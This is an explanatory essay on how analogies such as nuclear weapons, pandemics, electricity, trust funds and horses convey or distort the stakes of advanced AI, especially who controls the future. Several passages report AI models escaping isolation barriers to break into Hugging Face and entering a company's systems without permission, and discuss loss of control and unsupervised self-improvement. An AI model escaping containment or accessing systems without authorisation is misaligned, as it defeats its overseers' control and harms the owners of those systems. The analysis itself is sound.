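# Analogies for the stakes of advanced AI: what they convey, what they distort and how well they explain control over the future

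## What an analogy does, and what is at stake with advanced AI

An analogy compares an unfamiliar thing with a familiar one to suggest that their parts are related in the same way. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or outperform people across most intellectual work, and writers rely heavily on analogies to explain it to the public. They have compared it with nuclear weapons, electricity, an inherited fortune, oil, and the position of gorillas in a world that humans run. Most of these comparisons are meant to convey the stakes, meaning what people could gain or lose. A comparison can get the amount at stake roughly right and still give a wrong picture of who would make the decisions once advanced AI exists.

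The psychologist Dedre Gentner used the analogy "A cigarette is like a time bomb" in her experiments. The cigarette is the target, the thing the analogy explains, and the bomb is the source, the familiar thing it draws on. A reader carries over a few connected relations: someone sets a process going, nothing visible happens for a long time, and then the process does serious harm. The reader leaves behind the wires and the ticking, and also several relations that hold for bombs. A bomber means to hurt other people, while a smoker mostly hurts himself. A bomb does its damage all at once. A working time bomb goes off at the set hour, but many smokers die of something else, so a reader who carried that relation over too would wrongly conclude that smoking kills every smoker.

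### How people interpret an analogy

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) sets out rules for this selection. In her theory, a person represents each domain as a set of objects, their attributes ("the sun is yellow") and the relations between them ("the planet revolves around the sun"). To interpret an analogy, the person pairs objects in the source with objects in the target, discards the attributes and tries to keep the relations. A student who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet, and infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Counting the features that two domains share would not predict these inferences. Gentner points out that 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, yet "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400".

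Some relations drop out as well. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle, that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations such as "causes" or "implies". Mass, distance, attraction and orbit form such a system, and temperature is not part of it. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. The forces also share a mathematical form, G·m₁m₂/R² for gravity and k·q₁q₂/R² for the electrical attraction, with charges in place of masses.

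Her evidence came partly from written interpretations of sentences like the one about the cigarette. Judges classed each statement in them as an attribute or a relation. Relations predominated in these interpretations, but not when the same people simply described objects. People gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational material. Those ratings measure which analogies people like, and Gentner treats truth as a separate question. A listener can work out what an analogy implies and then reject it, much as one can understand "man bites dog" without believing it. A later overview, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), lists the checks that remain once someone has drawn the inferences. The inferences must fit together structurally, they must not contradict what is already known about the target, and they should bear on the person's goal if there is one.

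A close structural fit is a poor substitute for those checks, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica in more respects than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, so the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars. Likewise, a comparison for AI does not become more probable because every part of its source has a counterpart.

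People also tend to choose comparisons based on surface resemblance. Gentner reports a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. People are therefore probably more likely to compare AI to robots than to trust funds, regardless of which comparison has the more useful structure.

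In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished positive, negative and neutral analogies, building on terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) repeats her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as the spherical shape of the earth and the moon. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as the earth having an atmosphere and the moon having none. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source (the earth) that the target (the moon) may or may not share. Humans belong in this group because the person knows the earth has them but does not yet know whether the moon does.

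The causal links inside the source determine which similarities and differences matter. People on earth depend on air, and the planet's roundness has little to do with keeping them alive, so the moon's lack of an atmosphere outweighs any number of similarities like shape. Hesse therefore required that the known differences include no essential feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that she treated "essential" as a fixed property of the comparison, when it depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. If the question is whether the moon casts a round shadow, the atmosphere hardly matters. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a case study of the economist Irving Fisher's models of money, adds that Hesse concentrated on the neutral features and paid too little attention to the negative ones.

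Bartha's own proposal, which the encyclopedia describes, addresses the first of these complaints. The person making the analogy states exactly how the known similarities connect to the inferred feature in the source, then checks whether the target lacks anything that the connection depends on. This is hard to do well with advanced AI because the neutral part is so large. Nobody has yet lived in a world where AI systems do most intellectual work.

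### To illustrate, to show possible, to argue likely

How much an analogy has to prove depends on how its author uses it. Often the author has already argued for a claim on other grounds and uses the analogy only to help the reader picture it. Teachers, for example, explain electric current as water flowing through a pipe, and Ohm's law would still hold if the comparison failed. Such an illustration is flawed if it gives the reader a false idea of the claim.

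An author may instead use a single real case to show that something is possible when someone else has ruled it out. Comparing a new material with asbestos, for example, shows that a useful, inert-looking substance can injure people decades after they breathe it in. This refutes the claim that harmless-looking materials never do that, but it doesn't show how many new materials will.

Philosophers distinguish a slightly stronger version of this use, in which an analogy shows that an idea deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an 1860 letter in which Darwin said that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then checked whether natural selection explained the facts. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which had previously been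 seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. The analogy was a reason to run tests, first on animals and finally on people, and their results supplied the evidence that he was right.

Arguing that something is *likely* takes much more. The shared features have to be relevant to the outcome, and the causes at work in the source have to be at work in the target. A single case also doesn't show how often the outcome occurs. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might well have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill thought this argument was weak because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. A rule that simply counted similarities would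 allow absurd inferences. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do.

Disputes about AI analogies often arise because people confuse these uses. A reader may mistake an illustration for evidence, or a critic may attack an analogy meant to show that something is possible by listing differences that would matter only to a forecast. The AI commentator Matthew Barnett complains that people offer analogies without showing that AI resembles the source. His complaint applies most strongly to analogies used to argue that an outcome is likely.

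### Benefiting and deciding

The stakes of advanced AI include gains, such as cures for diseases and far cheaper goods, as well as losses. The most extreme loss is described as existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. Another is disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to influence what happens to them, whether or not anyone harms them. This could happen through misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend, or because people hand decisions over to AI one by one. Disempowerment is difficult to express in money.

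Suppose a grandmother leaves a farm and some shares in trust for her granddaughter Clara. Trustees own and manage the property, and Clara receives the income. She has wealth, meaning claims on goods and services that hold only while someone enforces them. In her case, a court would make the trustees pay. The tenant who works the farm holds the resources, meaning the physical means of doing things, such as land, water and machinery (in the case of AI, also energy and computing power). He may still be poor, and the trustees can decline to renew his lease. The trustees have control, though they may earn only a modest fee. They choose whether to plant a forest that will take sixty years to mature or to sell the land to a quarry. If they sell, Clara's income may well go up, and she will have benefited without deciding anything.

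Here, "control over the future" means the power to decide what happens in the long run and to change that decision later. The ability to change it matters as much as the first choice. The grandmother decided a great deal when she wrote the trust deed, but she is dead and cannot revise it if it turns out badly. The trustees can still revise their plans, but only within the deed's terms.

One reasonable objection to drawing the line so sharply is that Clara can sue trustees who cheat her, and can spend her income on lawyers, land of her own or a political campaign. In ordinary life wealth does buy control, because courts outside the trust enforce her claims and other people have things to sell. But if AI systems ran the courts, the police and the markets as well as the farm, her income would last only as long as those systems, or whoever directed them, kept paying it.

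The other objection is that benefiting is what matters, and that Clara might do better with wise and kind trustees than by managing the farm herself. That may be true, and some people would accept such an arrangement for humanity as a whole. But it makes her welfare depend on the trustees staying wise and kind, with no remedy if they change, and many people also want a say for its own sake. An analogy cannot settle that disagreement, but it should at least let the reader see it. A comparison that mentions only a sum of money hides it, because the same sum could describe Clara's position or that of someone who owns a farm outright.

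### How much, and how likely

The size of the stakes is separate from their probability. If a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is the probability times the amount, or $300. If the house were worth $3 million, the expected loss would be ten times higher, but the chance of fire would be the same.

Analogies blur the difference between how much is at stake and how likely it is, because they usually suggest a likelihood too. Calling a cigarette a time bomb conveys how much harm it can do, but also implies that the harm is nearly certain. Comparing the gains from AI to a lottery jackpot would make them seem very unlikely, since almost nobody wins the lottery. Two people can agree on what humanity would lose in an AI catastrophe while one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 50%. Both could use the same analogy for the loss, but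 neither could use it to show that the other's estimate is wrong. For that, they would need evidence about AI systems and the people building them.

### Why AI attracts so many analogies

In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups by what they emphasise.

| Group | What the analogies concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
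| Essence | What AI is | Brain, black box, alien |
| Operation | How AI works | Agent, evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids" |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, "mind children" |
| Function | How people use AI | Nuclear weapons, electricity, judge |
| Impact | Unintended risks and benefits | Pollutant, black swan, usurper of human decision-making |

Maas gives three reasons why there are so many analogies for AI. "Intelligence" is an everyday word with several meanings and value judgements attached. Thinking machines appeared in popular culture long before the current systems existed. And AI has uses in so many fields that lawyers, neuroscientists, economists and philosophers have all described it in their own terms. Members of the public also describe it in their own terms. Cheng and colleagues gathered more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative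 American sample over twelve months, according to *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research by Making Science Public.

Maas is mainly concerned with policy, which he finds analogies influence from the laboratory to the courtroom. They affect what engineers and investors support, as well as which scholars study a technology and with which tools. For example, calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" helped to sustain interest in them after General Motors cancelled its early electric car. Analogies also influence which problems reach the political agenda and which remedies look natural. Regulators who treat AI as a "product" turn to product-safety law, which does little about risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. In American courts, a chatbot might share some of the legal protection given to platforms that host other people's words if judges liken it to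 a search engine, but its maker might be liable for what it produces if they regard it as a creator of content. This influence has limits, since most participants in a 2011 study still favoured law-and-order policies after reading a description of crime as a "virus".

An analogy is a kind of frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features prominent. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) gives the example of describing AI as a "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. Maas makes a similar point about describing data as "oil". The comparison presents data as a commodity belonging to whoever extracts it, so it draws attention away from the data's history before collection and from whether anyone took it unfairly. Calling data "labour" instead emphasises the ownership rights of the people who generate it.

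Maas concludes that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right when the question is what to emphasise, but it is too generous when an analogy supports a factual claim about what AI will do or who will be in charge, because the relation it carries over may not hold. Several analogies on his list touch on power or on human oversight of machines, but the only one he explains in terms of control over the future is AI as a usurper of human decision-making. A reader learns very little from the word "usurper" about how people might lose that control while living comfortably.

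## Nuclear weapons and pandemics

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the chance of AI causing human extinction, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google but none from Meta, according to *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*.

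Taken literally, the sentence is about priorities. The signatories gave no probability of extinction, didn't explain how it would happen, and didn't claim that AI resembles a bomb or a virus. Someone could agree with the sentence and still think that AI works like neither. Pandemics and nuclear war barely resemble each other. Governments build nuclear weapons on purpose, while a pandemic may begin with an animal virus, without anyone intending it. Both could kill enormous numbers of people in many countries, and governments already spend money on preventing both.

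Many people read more into the statement than it said. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went a little further. "On par" adds a claim about size that "alongside" doesn't make. A reader who then pictures a mushroom cloud also assumes that AI is a weapon somebody sets off. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement conveys how much people could lose, but not who would be making the decisions.

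### Why some Americans disagreed

In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample whether they agreed with the same statement and why, and 31.2% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the dissenters' reasons by theme, and some people gave more than one.

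| Reason for disagreeing | Share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Many of the people who complained about priorities objected to the comparison itself. One found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

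These people were disputing a ranking, and Rethink Priorities point out that "alongside" could mean that AI is equally important, roughly in the same class, or just somewhere on the list. Someone who rejects the first reading may still want governments to act on AI, so probably fewer than 26% of Americans think there is nothing to worry about. For the same reason, we can't tell how many of the 59% rank AI level with nuclear war. The answers also don't establish that the comparison put anyone off, because every respondent saw the same wording.

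The respondents gave their answers about timing in 2023. One pointed out that nothing had happened in the 39 years since their 1984 paper on the dangers of AI. Another said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Some respondents might answer differently after the events of summer 2026, described below.

The dissenters who trusted in human control are more relevant here. "AI will always rely on humans," one wrote, and another expected it to do only what people program it to do. This belief is roughly true of nuclear weapons, since a warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it, so comparing AI with them does nothing to correct the belief.

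### What the nuclear comparison gets right

The comparison conveys that the harm could be global and irreversible, and could kill people who had no part in the decisions that caused it. It also conveys rivalry, since each state builds nuclear weapons partly because it fears that others will, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had any. AI companies often describe their own position this way.

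Hinton has drawn a hopeful conclusion from this rivalry. Nobody wins a nuclear war, so even enemies have a reason to cooperate in avoiding one, and he thinks the same is true of an AI takeover. His argument works if the AI escapes everyone's control, since the state that built it loses too. It works less well if a government or company keeps control of a very powerful system and uses it against its rivals, because that government or company may well win.

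Nuclear weapons also offer a precedent for treaties, but it is less encouraging than speakers tend to imply. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed when the Soviet Union rejected it. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons, and three more have tested them since. The treaty probably slowed the spread a good deal, but it came more than twenty years after Hiroshima and applied to a technology that changed slowly.

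### What it leaves out

A bomb has no aims, and it can't anticipate or resist being dismantled. It also doesn't improve itself, whereas AI systems already do part of the research used to develop their successors.

Persuading companies to hold back AI is much harder than persuading governments to give up warheads. Warheads cost governments a great deal and earn them nothing, so two governments that each scrap a thousand save on upkeep. A company that withdraws an AI model loses revenue, and its customers lose something they use every day. A treaty can also ban or limit warheads by type because they have only one use, whereas the same AI system could find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair or for a thief to exploit.

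Inspectors can track the materials for nuclear weapons more easily than they could track AI, because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb and uses that figure in its accounting. AI chips can also be counted, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

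The nuclear analogy's most important omission about control over the future is who makes decisions afterwards. A nuclear war would destroy much of the future, but the survivors, though poor, ill and few, would still decide what to do next. With advanced AI, people could lose that ability even while their cities stand and their incomes rise. Someone who thinks only of nuclear weapons will count every year without a sudden catastrophe as a success, including years in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI.

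### Deterrence and non-proliferation

Hendrycks later based a strategy on the nuclear comparison. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), he, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. They reasoned that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate every other state or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil the model's training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from making the attempt. The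 three think this deterrence already exists between the great powers, and they also propose it as a strategy.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it hides missiles in submarines so that it still can. Under the AI version, a state threatens to strike before anyone has attacked, so everyone needs to recognise when a rival has gone too far. A missile launch is easier to recognise as that point than a training run somewhat larger than the last one, and satellites may not be able to detect an advance in algorithms. A government that guesses wrong will either bomb a harmless data centre in a nuclear-armed country or act too late. Even if the deterrence works, it preserves a balance between governments and doesn't guarantee that the people living under them keep control of what they have delegated to AI.

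*Superintelligence Strategy* also borrows the idea of non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips as they do fissile material, and would help companies guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued against relying on this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Her main point is that a given level of AI capability is expensive to reach at first and then becomes cheap. If the computing power required halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about ten a decade from now. Enriching uranium has also become easier, but it remains slow and demanding for most countries.

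To stop a capability from spreading under those conditions, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers and more and more of their owners. Toner would rather governments used the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience to non-proliferation, partly because restricting access concentrates power.

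This seems a strong argument about misuse, where the danger comes from the many people who will eventually have a copy of today's best model. It is weaker when applied to the danger that a new system escapes its makers' control. The first such system would probably come from one of the few companies with enough chips to train it, so knowing where the chips are could still be useful.

### Pathogens

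The pandemic analogy conveys some dangers that the nuclear analogy misses. A virus copies itself, crosses borders without anyone's order and spreads exponentially, so a government that waits for proof of danger usually acts too late. An outbreak may also begin with an accident during well-intentioned laboratory research. Anthropic had this kind of danger in mind in 2023, when it modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories apply to microbes. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory generally knows what the Ebola virus does before ordering a sample, while an AI company has to train a model before it can find out everything the model can do.

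David Manheim, who has worked on both kinds of risk, argues that biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are studied intensively. AI could do harm through bodies too, but also through computer networks, markets, courts and elections, many of which are poorly understood and few of which were built to withstand a clever opponent. Public health also has vaccines, surveillance and long practice at containing outbreaks. Manheim therefore thinks lessons from one field will seldom transfer directly to the other. He wants experts to compare the two carefully and people who address the public to stop using biorisk as shorthand for AI risk.

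A reader objected in the comments that nobody can explain anything without analogies. Even someone told that AI runs on computer chips will think of other things that run on chips and be misled in some respects. The reader's example of a fair comparison was that millions of hobbyists may freely invent programming languages, but nobody wants them inventing viruses or new ways to enrich uranium. An explainer can then argue that AI belongs with viruses and uranium enrichment.

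Manheim conceded that someone can reasonably say that AI is advancing exponentially and that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early, but he objects to the bare claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. By the end the two largely agreed, since both accept a comparison that names the shared property and explains why it matters. Bartha's account of sound analogies has a similar requirement.

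### At the Security Council in September 2026

In press accounts from September 2026, officials compared AI to nuclear weapons more readily than the heads of AI companies did. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that on 16 September a diplomat running for UN secretary-general asked governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. She also warned that a third world war would involve AI, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). The comparison was already familiar at the UN. A year earlier, South Korea's president had reminded the Security Council that nuclear weapons were the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center.

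France convened a Council meeting on AI for 23 September. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI with the dawn of the atomic age and with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He called on states to regulate AI now, "just as with the atom back then".

Barrot explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France had called the meeting because of that summer's incidents. OpenAI's models had got past the barriers meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission. Nothing in the history of nuclear technology resembles this, so Barrot needed an example like HAL, a machine that acts against its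 makers' instructions, and the best-known examples are fictional. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" stoke fear and lead to poor decisions, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He thought the biggest risk was a few companies and countries having powerful AI when others don't.

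Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they do other critical technologies, with compulsory liability insurance and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, lists medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as the models for this proposal. Bengio's comparison with nuclear energy fits AI better than one with nuclear weapons, because power stations earn money, their owners want to run them, and a regulator can close one without starting a war. But a regulator licenses a reactor after engineers have shown that the design is safe, and Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies have "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. By that standard, the most powerful AI systems would presumably not get a licence yet.

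Amodei's proposals resembled arms control, though the reports don't record him mentioning nuclear weapons. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and notices to other countries about serious incidents. Verification is the most difficult of these. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing it. The United States wanted no new system. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with new global governance, ABC News reports.

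The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI recalling times when rival countries had come together "in the face of a powerful new technology", though he didn't say which technology he meant. He described the two outcomes he most wanted to avoid without using a comparison. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he said, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*, or a few people could use AI to impose their views on everyone else. Both outcomes leave somebody or something in charge, which a comparison to nuclear war cannot convey.

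## Electricity, the Industrial Revolution and the horse

By early 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was calling AI "the new electricity". He told an audience at Stanford that electricity had transformed almost every industry a century earlier, and that he had a hard time thinking of one that AI would not transform. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in January 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and added that fire also kills people. The Press and Journal quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that human-level AI would be at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, and possibly "more like the advent of electricity or even fire".

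Economists class steam power and electricity as general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries adopt them, they keep improving and they make further inventions possible. The first power stations were built to sell electric light, and radios and refrigerators came later. Comparing AI to electricity therefore conveys that its effects will reach far beyond software companies and that most of its uses may not exist yet. The comparison also suggests that AI is passive. Electric current does nothing useful until somebody plugs in a machine, and nobody has had to consider whether it would resist being switched off, as they may have to with AI.

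### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He expects the change to take a decade instead of a century. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he made much the same claim there in June.

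The Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British income per person, adjusted for prices, grew by about a third between 1700 and 1820, then almost tripled between 1820 and 1913. Growth in the second period averaged 1.1% a year, less than many rich countries have managed since, but it cut the time needed for incomes to double from some 270 years to about 60.

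Hassabis didn't specify what would be ten times larger, and the choice matters enormously. Squeezing the 93 years after 1820 into 9.3 gives these results:

| What "ten times" could mean | Income per person after 9.3 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same rise in income, ten times faster | 2.9 times the starting level | 12% |
| Ten times the rise in income, ten times faster | 20 times | 38% |
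| Ten such revolutions in a row, all within 9.3 years | about 40,000 times | 212% |

China's income per person grew by roughly 9% a year in its fastest three decades, so the top row is extreme but imaginable. No large economy has sustained anything like the second row. The third row is the literal meaning of The Decoder's headline, though presumably nobody means it. An audience that hears "ten times the Industrial Revolution" learns that the speaker expects a huge change, but learns very little about its size.

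Living standards also lagged behind output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. At ten times the speed, that sixty-year pause would last six years, but the political remedies would have to speed up as well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and even then about four in ten men and all women couldn't vote in national elections. Those 52 years would shrink to about five, or a single parliamentary term. Hassabis's version of the comparison thus conveys one real threat to people's control over the future, that they may have too little time to exercise it, but it assumes that the decisions are theirs.

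### The argument for "normal technology"

The most developed argument from these comparisons is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be another. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They expect AI to transform the economy, but only over decades, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. They call this future their median outcome and put no probability on it.

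Their case for slow change rests on four stages, which *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers find a new method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and then organisations and laws change to make good use of the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the early stages need feedback from the later ones.

Factories are the standard example of how slowly electricity raised productivity. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. This required new buildings and managers who thought differently. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, almost 40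 years passed after Edison's first generating station before the effect was visible in productivity statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish deployment, when a company makes a capability available, from diffusion, when people change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

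These figures are old for AI, and the first is weaker evidence than it looks. The two also report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use one. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to benefit from electric motors, whereas OpenAI needed only a product update to get more people using thinking models, although hospitals and courts will be harder to change.

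### Slow change and human control

The word "normal" has caused much of the argument. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They wrote in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

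*AI is not normal technology* makes a stronger objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but argues that gradual effects alone don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal, as Narayanan and Kapoor infer. This seems right, and it matters most for the question of control. Electricity spread slowly because organisations are slow to rebuild themselves, and this slows AI's spread too. But people stayed in charge of electricity for an unrelated reason, which is that electricity, unlike AI agents, doesn't make plans and act on them. The history of electrification is therefore good evidence that AI's effects may be delayed, but hardly any evidence about whether people will stay in control of it.

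Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reader could believe their economics without accepting their separate argument for control. They claim in the guide that people can control AI systems even if nobody solves misalignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That became harder to believe after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in suggests that better barriers around such models are hard to build, though it doesn't show that they would fail.

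The two sides differ most over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, this happens largely inside one company's laboratory. Such a company invents the methods, builds the tools and is their first user, so it can skip most of the delays that slowed electrification.

Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted somewhat on whether self-improving AI would undermine their thesis. In their September 2025 guide, they maintained that it would not, because the main limits on AI's power come from institutions and the economy, but they granted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself. Two months later, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues, including some of the *AI 2027* forecasters, agreed that alignment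 was unsolved and that governments should prevent unmonitored self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs, though he added that this possibility did not worry him much.

Narayanan, who co-wrote the electricity comparison, later named a condition under which it would fail. Commenting on a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its research it had automated, he wrote that people can stay in control as long as they oversee the process at enough points. He thinks this "can break" under full self-improvement, with no people in the loop, and he would rather governments regulate that than limit computing power.

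How close that condition is is disputed. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power could also explain part of the gain. Even if the estimate is right, people at Anthropic still choose what to work on, and a doubled pace is compatible with both views of what happens next.

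### Leontief's horses

Steam and electricity mostly replaced muscle, and people moved into work that needed their brains. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry about what is left for people once machines replace brains as well. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief expected the role of humans in production to shrink as the role of horses in farming had when tractors first reduced and then eliminated it.

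Earlier technology had increased demand for horses. Between 1840 and 1900, while Americans built their railways, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold to more than 21 million, because goods had to be hauled to and from the stations. The number peaked at roughly 26 million in the 1910s, then fell to about 3 million by 1960. An observer in 1900 could have cited sixty years of growth as evidence that new machines increase demand for horses. People now make the same argument about human workers, but the decline of the horse shows that such a trend can end.

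Working for less would not have saved the horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always a wage at which they could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose a tractor does a horse's daily ploughing for $1. The horse's work is then worth at most $1 a day to a farmer, and if its hay and stabling cost $1.50, he will get rid of it, however well it ploughs. Workers may always have a comparative advantage in something, as economists sometimes reassure them, but this guarantees them a job at some wage, which might not cover rent and food.

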